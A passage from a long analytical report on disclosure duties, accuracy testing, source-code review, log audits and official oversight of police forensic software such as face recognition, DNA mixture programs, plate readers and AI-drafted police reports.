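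Colorado's duty also covers an agency's own use of the software. If a bank investigator circulates a picture and a stranger sends back a name, as happened in Kimberlee Williams's case, the arresting force can truthfully say it used no such service. Maryland's wording is broader because it covers technology that played a part in the investigation. But a prosecutor could read "results that led to further steps" to mean only the person police pursued, which would leave a Maryland defendant without the photographs that Lynch wanted.

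Maryland also bars prosecutors from showing face-search results to a trial jury. They can use a result to obtain a warrant only if independent evidence supports it. Trial judges there will not hold hearings on whether the software is reliable, so defendants rely more on disclosure than they would in Minnesota.

None of these duties can produce a record that police did not keep. Virginia's 2022 law addresses this by requiring local police to keep search records that are sufficient for discovery. If Minnesota had had that rule in 2020, the analyst in Archambault's case would have had to save her 20 photographs.

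Penalties matter because the person who knows about the search often isn't the person who must disclose it. A Maryland prosecutor can't disclose what a detective has left out of the file, and Miami's prosecutors blamed their own failure to disclose on the police. A judge who excludes evidence or postpones a trial gives prosecutors a reason to ask the police about searches. These penalties affect the police only indirectly, and only if the defence finds out about the breach.

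### Reports that software drafted

Software that drafts police reports raises the same problem in another form, because others rely on those reports to learn about the case. Axon's Draft One produces drafts that officers edit and sign. Prosecutors use the report to decide on charges, and defence lawyers use it to test the officer's memory. If the officer later testifies to something the report got wrong, the defence lawyer will want to know whether the officer or the program wrote that part.

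As first designed, Draft One did not keep the original draft, so nobody could compare the program's text with the officer's edits. Axon's customers could still see which officers had used the program. In July 2025 the EFF published a recording of an Axon product manager explaining that not keeping the draft was deliberate: "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches".

There is a reasonable case for not keeping the software's drafts, since police don't keep every version that an officer types, the officer swears to the final text, and the recording still exists for anyone who doubts it. But a software draft, unlike an officer's own abandoned sentences, contains claims that he may have accepted without remembering the event. The recording helps only with what the microphone caught, and it can't show whether a line about a suspect's furtive movements began with the officer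 or the program. Running the audio through the software again wouldn't settle this either, since the wording can vary between runs and the company may have changed the model.

In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with such tools. An officer who signs a report containing a false statement damages his credibility as a witness in later cases, even if the software introduced the error.

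Utah and California both passed laws in 2025. Utah's requires a report containing AI-generated text to say so, and the officer must certify that he has checked it. California's goes further. From January 2026:

1. Every page of the report must state that an officer used AI to write it, and the report must name the program.
2. The officer must sign a statement that he has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.
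3. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
4. It must also keep a record of who used the program and which recordings the program drew on.

A defence lawyer in California can therefore see from a report's first page that there is a draft to request. In Utah, the lawyer learns that software wrote part of the report but may have no draft to compare it with. Neither law makes an unmarked report inadmissible. Both depend on officers to admit using the program, though in California a supervisor can check what they say against the usage record.

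### Evidence rules and leads that nobody offers

Two federal proposals would tighten the rules on software evidence. One is Rule 707, which the judicial committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence published in August 2025. At present a party might avoid the test for expert opinion by offering a program's output without calling an expert. Rule 707 would apply that test to the output itself, so the judge would have to find that it rested on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The comment period ended in February 2026, and because further stages remain, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

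Representative Mark Takano of California introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but Congress has never passed it. The bill would have federal scientists set testing standards for forensic software, give defendants access to the software used in their cases, and stop companies from using trade-secret privilege to withhold relevant evidence. It would have helped in a dispute like Corey Pickett's over TrueAllele if it had applied to state courts.

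Rule 707 does not help Ray Dunn, because it applies only when a party offers the output to a court. The Ohio case shows how easily prosecutors can avoid such a rule. When Tolbert asked for a hearing on whether face recognition was reliable, prosecutors said they would not introduce it at trial, so the court had no reason to hold one. A stricter rule could make matters slightly worse by giving prosecutors another reason to keep a weak result out of court and build the case on the witness who agreed with it.

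The Takano bill would reach further than Rule 707, because a right to examine software need not depend on an admissibility hearing. But the bill is aimed mainly at software that analyses evidence, such as a DNA mixture, and a defendant has to know about the analysis before he can ask to examine it.

Human Rights Watch proposed a broader duty in its 2018 report on parallel construction. It urged Congress to require the government to give defendants complete information about how the investigation of them began, with special procedures for classified material and informants. Because this duty would apply whatever tool investigators used, it would cover a face search, a plate-reader alert or a tip from Border Patrol's financial analysis, and Congress would not have to amend the law for each new technology.

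A law that broad would be harder to follow than Maryland's. Many investigations don't have one clear beginning, and the arresting officer may not know where a tip came from. Prosecutors would need a written record of how the tip passed from each agency to the next. The Special Operations Division avoided creating such records, which is a good reason to require them, but the duty would probably have to bind the agency that supplies the tip as well as the prosecutor who receives the case.

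### Burden and secret methods

Officials object most often to the burden of disclosure. After *Miles*, a spokesman for New Jersey's attorney general welcomed the finding that defendants have no automatic right to "unnecessarily burdensome, proprietary information" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The objection is fair for source code, which a county prosecutor doesn't hold and may have to get from a company in another state, but weak for the basic items. The attorney general's lawyers had told the court that it was prudent to disclose which image police used, what matches came back and the general context, because such information is less burdensome to produce and more likely to help. The state's police chiefs also accepted that defendants could obtain evidence about how police used the tool.

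Records are harder to get when the search crosses a border, as it did for Arteaga. A small force can't compel the New York police to describe their database, but it can decline to use an outside service that won't return a full report with the name it supplies. If prosecutors bear the risk of missing records, police have a reason to ask for them at the time of the search, when an analyst can save them in a few seconds.

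The other objection is that disclosure teaches criminals how to avoid detection. As with stingrays, disclosing only that police used the tool reveals little. Some details of face searches are more sensitive, such as which private databases a force can search or how poor an image has to be before the software fails, but the *Arteaga* court expressly allowed for a protective order and a private review.

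Disclosure duties could also cause delay. A defendant could demand records he doesn't need, hoping prosecutors will drop the case, and a victim may wait longer for a trial. Making basic disclosure automatic would reduce this risk, because the parties would have to argue only about the rest. Archambault's hearing on the software took place more than three and a half years after prosecutors charged him, which was too long for both sides in a case over a television.

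All these duties begin when somebody is charged. Police may question a person, visit him at work or stop his car because of a face search, and never charge him. He then has no prosecutor to send him the candidate list, and no judge to complain to. Lesley's article on *Miles* raises the same gap in its title, which asks about "the rest of us". For people who are never charged, any check on the software has to come from someone who can examine the searches as a whole.

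## How a closed system can be audited

An auditor can examine thousands of searches at once, but what an audit can establish depends largely on what the company and the police let the auditor see.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box accuracy test | Permission to run the software on chosen inputs | How often it errs on those inputs | How often it errs on police images |
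| Source-code review | The code, and time to read it | Whether the program does what its makers describe | Whether the method is sound |
| Adversarial test | Permission to run the software on inputs designed to make it fail | How badly it fails in conditions like those of a case | How often those conditions occur |
| Use-log audit | The record of searches | Who searched for whom, and the stated reason | Whether the reason was true |
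| Outcome audit | Case files, from the search to the verdict | What police did with the results | Errors that nobody discovered |
| Cryptographic proof | The company's cooperation, before and after use | Which version of the software produced a result | Whether the result was right |

### Accuracy tests from outside

In a black-box test, the tester gives the software inputs with known answers and counts its mistakes, without seeing the code. Two public laboratories, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, run influential tests of face recognition. For searches of one face against a gallery of many, they measure two rates. The hit rate is the share of searches for someone in the gallery that find that person. The false-alarm rate is the share of searches for someone not in the gallery that return at least one face scoring above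 the threshold. The false match rate is instead measured per comparison, and one search can involve millions of comparisons.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program that British forces use to search the Police National Database. The program is a version of Cognitec's FaceVACS, the software in Gerald Archambault's Minnesota case. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not.

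With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but every search for somebody who isn't in the gallery raises a false alarm. The laboratory therefore also measured both rates at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarms, everyone | False alarms, white people | False alarms, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
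| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. That fits a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.8 the false-alarm rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so an average for all Black people would have hidden how badly the software did on Black women. The rate for white people amounts to about one false alarm in roughly 1,600 searches, so the ratio of roughly 250 to 1 between Black women and white people is very imprecise, although the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

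The burden of these errors falls mainly on Black women whose custody photographs the police hold, not on the women in the probe images.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the new program on the same volunteers. On the program's own scale, the highest score it gave a wrong face was 3,051 and the lowest it gave a right one was 3,981, so any threshold between the two found the right person every time and raised no false alarms. The laboratory identified this gap after seeing the scores, so the test shows that a perfect threshold existed for these photographs. New photographs could narrow or close the gap.

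At a looser threshold, where the overall false-alarm rate was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory did not find this difference statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the Cognitec result, which is a reason to test again with more people.

NIST runs a much larger test, in which companies submit algorithms and NIST runs them on government photographs. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs and 858,098 probe images from application offices. NIST had no data on ethnicity, so it used country of birth instead and compared men and women from four regions. In one example, the false-alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern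 European women.

In 2019 NIST reported that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes these differences to an algorithm giving systematically higher scores to one group than another, which can happen when its training photographs include too few people from that group. Poor photography can't fully explain the differences, because they also appear with good images. Some products now show small differences, so a police force that buys one with large differences could have chosen one of those instead.

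The leading products also keep improving. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people, and had made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in a test on visa and border photographs. Companies advertise their best results, but NIST publishes the full tables, so a buyer can check the claims.

### What a test with no errors proves

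A test that finds no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. Suppose that software errs with probability p in each independent trial. The chance that n trials produce no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n independent trials. If that chance is below 5%, a tester who has seen no errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without an error.

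The Idemia test had 3,914 searches in which a false alarm was possible, so at best it can show a false alarm rate below about 1 in 1,300. Even that limit is too low, because the searches weren't independent. Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, and someone who looks like a stranger in the gallery will probably look like him in all ten. Counting people instead of searches gives a limit of 1 in 134, or 1 in 20 for the 60 Black women among the volunteers. The right limits lie between those from counting searches and those from counting people.

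British forces run about 25,000 searches of the national database each month. If none of the people they were looking for were in it, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 19 false alarms a month, and 1 in 134 would mean about 187. These are the highest rates consistent with the test results, and the real ones may be far lower. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "highly accurate and without bias". The test supports the claim of accuracy for clear photographs, but it cannot establish that the algorithm is unbiased, because it included too few people from each group to rule out a modest difference.

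The same caution applies to tests of live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at two of the three thresholds tested. A small test can produce that result even when a real difference exists.

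### Why laboratory scores don't carry over to the street

The British tests included no images like the still of Ray Dunn's robber, who had his hood up and was filmed from above. Every test photograph had to be in focus, and the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. Police searches typically start with images from CCTV, doorbell cameras, dashcams and social media. Because poor pictures of a culprit score lower, a force may well set the new program's threshold below the range that gave perfect results in the tests, where false alarms appear.

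The false-alarm rate depends on the gallery as well as the picture. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, over 100 times as many as the test gallery. If each comparison carried the same small, independent risk, and the mix of people stayed the same, Cognitec's 2.7% false-alarm rate at 0.8 would rise to about 94%. Some algorithms, as NIST points out, do not treat a search as a series of separate comparisons, so the real figure could be quite different, though it would be unwise to expect it to stay at 2.7%.

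The database also has a different mix of people from the test gallery. Black women made up a sixth of the gallery but about 1% of arrests in the figures that the National Physical Laboratory cites, while white men made up about 70% of those arrests. If the database resembles those arrests, it contains about six times as many images of Black women as the gallery did, and over 400 times as many of white men. The gap in false alarms between groups would then probably be much narrower than in the laboratory, because the database would contain so many more potential look-alikes for white men. NIST warns that its own figures don't generalise to other galleries for the same reason.

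A test result also applies only to the version tested. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, but the police database still used the old one, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Patrick Grother of NIST lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk in slides with results up to 2026. A police force could also cite an excellent score for a version it hasn't installed.

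Field results depend heavily on conditions. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that only 2% of searches in Scotland produced a match, partly because many custody photographs were unusable. The laboratory's 99% counts only searches for people known to be in the gallery. The two figures aren't comparable, because nobody knows how many of the people Scottish police were looking for were in their gallery.

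Live face recognition is easier to test on the street. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. With one error, the rule of three becomes roughly 4.7/n, which here puts the false-alert rate below about 1 in 100,000. This limit is somewhat too low because commuters who pass the same camera every day aren't independent trials. A system can also have a very low false-alert rate and still find hardly anybody. The trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests.

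### Reading the source code

A black-box test might not have exposed the fault in New York City's DNA software. The city's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret DNA mixtures and used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For over five years, defence teams asked to examine it without success. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the city to let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, read the code. He found that it discarded some of the evidence, using a function the medical examiner had not disclosed.

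FST calculated a likelihood ratio at each of a set of places on the genome, called loci. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and one below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. FST then multiplied the ratios together. The hidden function dropped a locus when the DNA variants found there were, taken together, very common in the population.

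Suppose, with invented numbers, that one locus has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and the others multiply to 100. The full calculation gives 10. Leaving out the first locus gives 100, which removes evidence in the suspect's favour and makes the case against him look ten times stronger. An analyst who saw only the final figure could not tell that a locus was missing.

*The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on samples from the medical examiner's validation study. The function discarded data in 104 of 439 samples, or 23.7%. The change tended to make people whose DNA was not in a sample look more like contributors. These results don't show how many defendants it harmed, because real cases also had other evidence.

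New York later replaced FST with STRmix, which scientists in New Zealand and Australia developed. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected results in 60 cases, although its developers described the effect as small. The developers publish a list of the errors they correct and allow defence experts to inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement. This arrangement is better than FST's because a lawyer can look up whether a known fault affected the version used in a client's case.

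Reading code can show that a program departs from its published method, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the method is right. In the New York murder case against Oral Hillary in 2016, TrueAllele gave no statistical support for a match to a DNA sample, while STRmix linked him to it. The programs model DNA mixtures differently, so they could have disagreed even if neither had coding errors. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated its use, and Hillary was acquitted.

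Code review is also slow. At ten lines an hour, an estimate that came up in the *Pickett* case, an expert would need over eight years to read TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. Face recognition programs use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights learned from photographs. The code that runs them may be short and free of errors, but an expert who had read every line still couldn't predict whose faces the program would confuse.

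### Trying to make the software fail

Forensic software usually comes with validation studies, but these report average performance on samples that the developer or a laboratory chose. A defendant needs to know how the program performs on evidence like that in his case. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) propose a way for the defence to find this out, which they call robust adversarial testing.

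1. The defence describes the conditions that might matter in its case, such as the number of people in a DNA mixture, how little DNA there was, and whether the real culprit might be a relative of the defendant.
2. Its expert assembles test samples with known contributors that cover those conditions.
3. The expert runs the software on them and looks for the plausible conditions under which it does worst, instead of averaging over all of them.
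4. The court hears that worst error rate along with the developer's average.

Suppose a program wrongly includes an innocent person in 1% of all validation samples, but in 15% of those with four contributors and very little DNA. If the sample in the case is of that kind, the jury should hear the 15% figure. For Dunn, an expert could photograph volunteers from above with their hoods up, blur the pictures to match the shop's still, and count how often the software put the wrong person near the top of its list.

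Testing software on samples with known answers doesn't require its source code, so a trade-secret claim is a weaker objection to this method. Testers need a working copy of the software, though, and a company can refuse to sell one to a defence expert or forbid testing in its licence. The defence also needs the samples, which are expensive to make, and someone who can run the experiment.

Prosecutors could fairly object that a determined expert will always find some condition in which software fails. If an expert tries 100 combinations of conditions, a few will look bad by chance. Judges could reduce this problem by requiring the defence to list its conditions before testing and explain why each resembles the case. The prosecution's expert can also retest the software under the worst condition with new samples.

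Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to more than a system's inputs and outputs. Input-output tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, don't let auditors examine a system's parts separately, and give little help in explaining why it failed. An auditor who has the model's weights can search directly for inputs that make it fail. The paper also recommends access to related material such as documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results. A company can allow much of this access on its own premises or through a secure connection, without handing over a copy.

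Their argument is about AI in general and draws heavily on language models, so it applies to some police tools better than others. Training data would help explain why Cognitec's software wrongly matched Black women, but police could see without an explanation that they should raise the threshold or buy different software. With a product like Cybercheck, internal access might have settled the dispute, which was over whether the claimed method existed at all.

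*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sets out levels of assurance for the largest AI developers, and aims to match the depth of an audit to how much trust people will place in it. The lowest level is a short review that relies largely on what the company provides, and the highest is continuous checking designed to catch deliberate deception. Police contracts could use similar levels, since a judge learns little from a report that calls software "independently audited" unless it also describes what the auditor was allowed to see.

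### Who searched for whom

An officer can use even a perfectly accurate plate reader to stalk someone. To find misuse, an auditor needs the use log, which should record at least who ran each search, when, on whom and why.

| Entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The officer's own login and the device | To establish who really ran the search |
| The person or agency who asked for it | To find searches run as favours |
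| The date, the plate or face, and the cameras or databases covered | To find repeated searches for one person, and needlessly wide ones |
| A case number | To compare the search with a case file |
| A specific reason | To judge whether the rules allowed it |
| The results, and what the officer did next | To trace the search into arrests and warrants |
| Any change to the log itself | To detect tampering |

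For face recognition, the log should also keep the probe image, the whole candidate list, the threshold and the version of the software.

Search logs can reveal how police use a closed system, but officers can easily defeat them, as Flock Safety's network of plate readers shows. Flock lets its police customers search one another's cameras, and each customer's log records searches by outsiders, so a single department's log can expose searches by police all over the country. In May 2025, reporters at 404 Media used a log from Danville, Illinois, to identify more than 4,000 searches that local police had apparently run for federal agents or for immigration purposes.

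Another log showed that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched over 83,000 cameras for a woman and recorded as its reason that she "had an abortion". The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. Had the office entered a vaguer reason, nobody outside it would have known to ask him about the search.

In 2025, EFF similarly analysed records on a larger scale, covering more than 12 million Flock searches over about ten months. It found that over 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. That is a minimum, because EFF could recognise such a search only if the officer had typed something that mentioned or hinted at the protest. Many officers typed only "investigation" or an abbreviation of it. Publicity may make this worse, since officers who have read about the Texas search have a good reason to write less.

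False reasons are harder to catch than vague ones. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock 228 times in 2023 to follow his former girlfriend and her new partner, and entered reasons such as a missing child or a drug case. In early 2026 prosecutors charged a Milwaukee officer over about 180 searches for two people connected with his private life, where the stated reason was "investigation". The log can also show the wrong user. In Palos Heights, Illinois, a federal drug agent used a local detective's password for immigration searches.

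Flock has added a menu of offence types for officers to choose from, which prevents blank and meaningless entries and makes searches easier to count. But the Sedgwick chief could have picked "missing person" from a list as easily as he typed it. A case number is a better safeguard if somebody checks that the case exists and relates to the plate.

An auditor who can't check every search can check a random sample. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly chosen searches all have a genuine case behind them, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all searches lack one. In a department that runs 50,000 searches a year, up to 500 could still be improper. The auditor should therefore also look for patterns, such as one officer repeatedly searching for the same plate without a case number, or searching for it late at night while off duty. A simple program could have flagged the Sedgwick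 chief's searches within days.

### Errors that leave no record

An outcome audit follows searches to their results. Ideally, it would show how often the tool identified the right person, but the police seldom find out because they usually learn whether a lead was right only if they pursue it. Courts test a lead only if prosecutors bring charges.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1,000 face searches each produce one name. Of these names, 700 are right, and the following happens to the 300 wrong ones.

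| What happens to the innocent person | Number | What the files show |
|---|---|---|
| A detective rules him out at the desk | 200 | A lead that went nowhere |
| Police question him or stop his car, then let him go | 70 | Often nothing |
| He is charged and pleads guilty, or a jury convicts him | 20 | A successful match |
| He is charged and then cleared | 10 | An error |

The files show ten errors in 1,000 searches, or 1%, but the real rate is 30%. The files also count 20 of the errors as successes. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get labeled right or wrong. Collecting more files doesn't solve it, since cases go missing for the same reason every year. The 200 people a detective ruled out may not have suffered much, but the 70 whom police questioned or stopped have a grievance that the statistics leave out.

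No official register records even the errors that come to light, so published counts of wrongful arrests differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, well below the ACLU's count a month later. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that British police ran more than half a million face searches on the national database between 2018 and 2024. It suggests that thousands of suspects could have been misidentified, but nobody has a count.

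Some police forces lack the data to begin an outcome audit. Police Scotland holds almost no data on how it uses retrospective facial search, Computer Weekly reported. The force searched 3,813 images on the national database in 2023–24, compared with 31,078 for London's Metropolitan Police, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

Live face recognition suffers less from this problem, because officers usually stop the person and check his identity within minutes, so they learn whether the alert was right. They still don't learn about the wanted people who walked past unnoticed. For searches made after the event, police can fill part of the gap by taking a random sample of searches and following every name on the candidate lists far enough to confirm it or rule it out, including names the detective would otherwise have ignored.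 This takes time and intrudes on innocent people, so the checks should rely on records such as work rosters where possible.

Auditors can also test a closed system by planting cases with known answers. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock evidence into its analysts' ordinary work, and they don't know which items are tests. A police force could do the same for facial recognition, using footage of volunteers who have agreed to have their photographs in the gallery. Removing some of those photographs would show what detectives do when the culprit isn't in the gallery. This would test the whole process, from the choice of probe image to the request for a warrant, which neither NIST nor the National Physical Laboratory examines.

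### Proving which version produced a result

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that a secret program demands. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that people affected by automated decisions need assurance that the same announced rules applied to everyone, and that seeing the source code is neither enough for this nor always necessary. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, apply related tools to legal disputes in which somebody must either reveal a secret to prove a claim or leave it unproved. A police supplier could use the scheme like this:

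1. Before police start using the software, the company takes the model m and a long random number r, puts both through a hash function H, and publishes the result, c = H(m, r). A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from c to the model, and the company can't feasibly find a different model that gives the same c.
2. An officer searches for probe image x and gets result y. The police keep both.
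3. If someone later disputes the result, the company produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data showing that the company knows some m and r for which H(m, r) = c, and that running m on x gives y.
4. The defence's expert checks the proof against c, x and y with a public program. The check reveals nothing else about m.

If the company had quietly updated the model between the search and the trial, it couldn't produce a valid proof. NIST or the National Physical Laboratory could publish c beside its test results, so that a court could be sure the detective had used the version that was tested. Publishing c would also have exposed a change like the one made to FST after an outside body had approved the program.

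Passing this check does not make a result accurate. A program that returned a random face for every search could pass every time, as long as it was the program the company had committed to. The proof also does not check whether the input is correct. Cybercheck placed Phillip Mendoza at a crime scene on the wrong date because somebody mistyped it, and a proof would only have confirmed that the software handled the wrong date correctly. Only a complete log could show that a detective had run three other stills first and kept the search with the most convenient answer.

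A company could go further and prove that its committed model achieves a certain score on a certain set of test images. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for such proofs that also covers how a model was trained. The score would still be only as informative as the test images, since laboratory results are a poor guide to performance on blurred stills.

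The main practical obstacle is that proving a large neural network ran correctly takes far more computing than running it. For a face search, the proof would have to cover the gallery as well as the model. A simpler arrangement would do for most disputes. The company publishes c and deposits the model with a laboratory that both sides trust, and the laboratory checks the hash and runs the search again. The laboratory has to see the model, which the cryptographic method avoids, but courts already trust outside experts with more sensitive things.

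### Who lets the auditor in

An auditor who depends on the police or the company for work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system at some of the factories. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring emissions is simpler than judging a face search, but the auditors' incentives are much the same.

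In Britain, the Home Office chose the Idemia algorithm partly for its performance in the department's own tests, then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results. The laboratory, a respected public body, published figures on the Cognitec software that embarrassed the Home Office, so the arrangement doesn't seem to have softened the findings. But the Home Office still decided what to test and which photographs to use. The laboratory's reports cover the algorithm and explicitly exclude the officers who review its results. Idemia also had to supply a program that let the testers run searches in bulk, so a less willing company could have obstructed the work.

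The client also controls what happens to the findings. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men, according to Liberty Investigates. The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about a week before the public did. The ICO called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Liberty Investigates also reported that police forces lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Their complaint is understandable, since any lost suspect might have been the culprit, but it shows why the people who use a tool shouldn't also set the standard it has to meet.

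Some auditors can act without the client's invitation. The ICO can audit police forces under data-protection law, and it has examined several forces' use of face recognition. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that one of them, Essex Police, had already paused its live cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. In the United States a judge can order access for a defence expert, as Caproni did with FST, but the order covers one case and usually binds the expert to secrecy. The FST findings reached other defendants only because ProPublica persuaded her to make the code public in 2017.

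Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, suggest treating AI auditors more like financial auditors, with accreditation by a public body and legally protected access. The British government announced something similar for police technology on November 4, 2026. A new watchdog would advise on standards and could ask a court to stop a force from using a tool if the force broke the rules. Forces could use only tools that had passed independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The announcement doesn't settle who would choose the testers, who would pay them, or whether they could examine police logs and case files as well as the software. If the Home Office or the forces keep those decisions, the watchdog will mostly see laboratory results for clear photographs.

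## What official audits of police tools have found

City, state and national auditors have examined face recognition in New York and Britain, gunshot detectors in Chicago and New York, and a crime-forecasting system in the Netherlands. Most checked whether the police had written rules and followed them. Few measured how often a tool was wrong. The police were usually free to ignore the auditors' recommendations.

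### New York's rejected recommendations

A 2013 city law gave the New York City Police Department (NYPD) an inspector general. The office is part of the Department of Investigation, the city's corruption watchdog, so it does not answer to the police commissioner. On its website, the NYPD describes the office's recommendations as non-binding, but the department must reply to each report within ninety days. Since 2020 the city's surveillance law, the POST Act, has also required the inspector general to audit the department's impact and use policies, public documents that describe what each tool does and the rules for using it.

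The first of these audits was NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022). By then the department had published 36 policies. Seitz, in *NYPD is refusing to comply with NYC's new surveillance tech laws*, reports that the inspectors found them too general to use in an audit, partly because a single policy could cover several technologies. The face recognition policy largely met the legal requirements but gave little information about how police used the software, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. Vague rules protect a police force from this kind of audit, because an auditor can't find that the wrong person ran a search if the policy doesn't state who may run one.

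The inspectors made 15 recommendations. The department rejected 14 and agreed to consider the other, which was to issue a press release when it published a new policy. The NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) tracks what happened to the recommendations afterwards.

| Status of the 15 recommendations | First response | Before February 2026 | April 2026 |
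|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Under consideration | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Accepted in principle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Partly implemented | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Implemented | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The department made most of its changes in February 2026, when it rewrote all its policies because the City Council had amended the POST Act in 2025. The amendment requires several measures the inspector general had proposed, including separate policies for distinct technologies and a record of each outside body that receives surveillance data.

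In January 2025, Jocelyn Strauber, then head of the Department of Investigation, told a council hearing why the police had rejected so many of its recommendations (citymeetings.nyc, *Reasons for NYPD's lower agreement rate with DOI recommendations*, 2025). She said the first surveillance report had deliberately gone beyond what the law required, so the police could refuse without breaking any law. In other cases, the police replied that they already did what the inspectors wanted, or disagreed with them.

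The department still rejects three of the recommendations. In two of them, the inspectors asked to see the terms on data access and retention in its contracts with surveillance companies, both existing contracts and new ones as the department signed them. Without those terms, an auditor can't tell whether a company may keep or look at the data that police feed into its product. The third recommendation was to set up a working group of police, council members and outside experts.

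The inspectors' review of the department's gang database went somewhat better, mainly because they followed up. In 2023 they found that officers had too little guidance on whom to add and often kept too little evidence to justify entries. The department has now implemented seven of their 17 recommendations and partly implemented three. It still refuses to let children and their parents appeal against an entry after a year without police contact. A second review in October 2025 produced 13 more recommendations, all of which the department accepted. This progress took about three years and would have done little in the meantime for someone police had wrongly listed in 2023.

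### The face searches of the Intelligence Division

In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025) asked the inspector general to investigate the NYPD's face searches and publish the findings in the next annual audit. It made the request after the arrest of Trevis Williams, whom an Intelligence Division unit had matched to a much shorter man, and after press reports about face recognition at the fire department. The inspectors published their report on November 17, 2026, and included the Society's letter.

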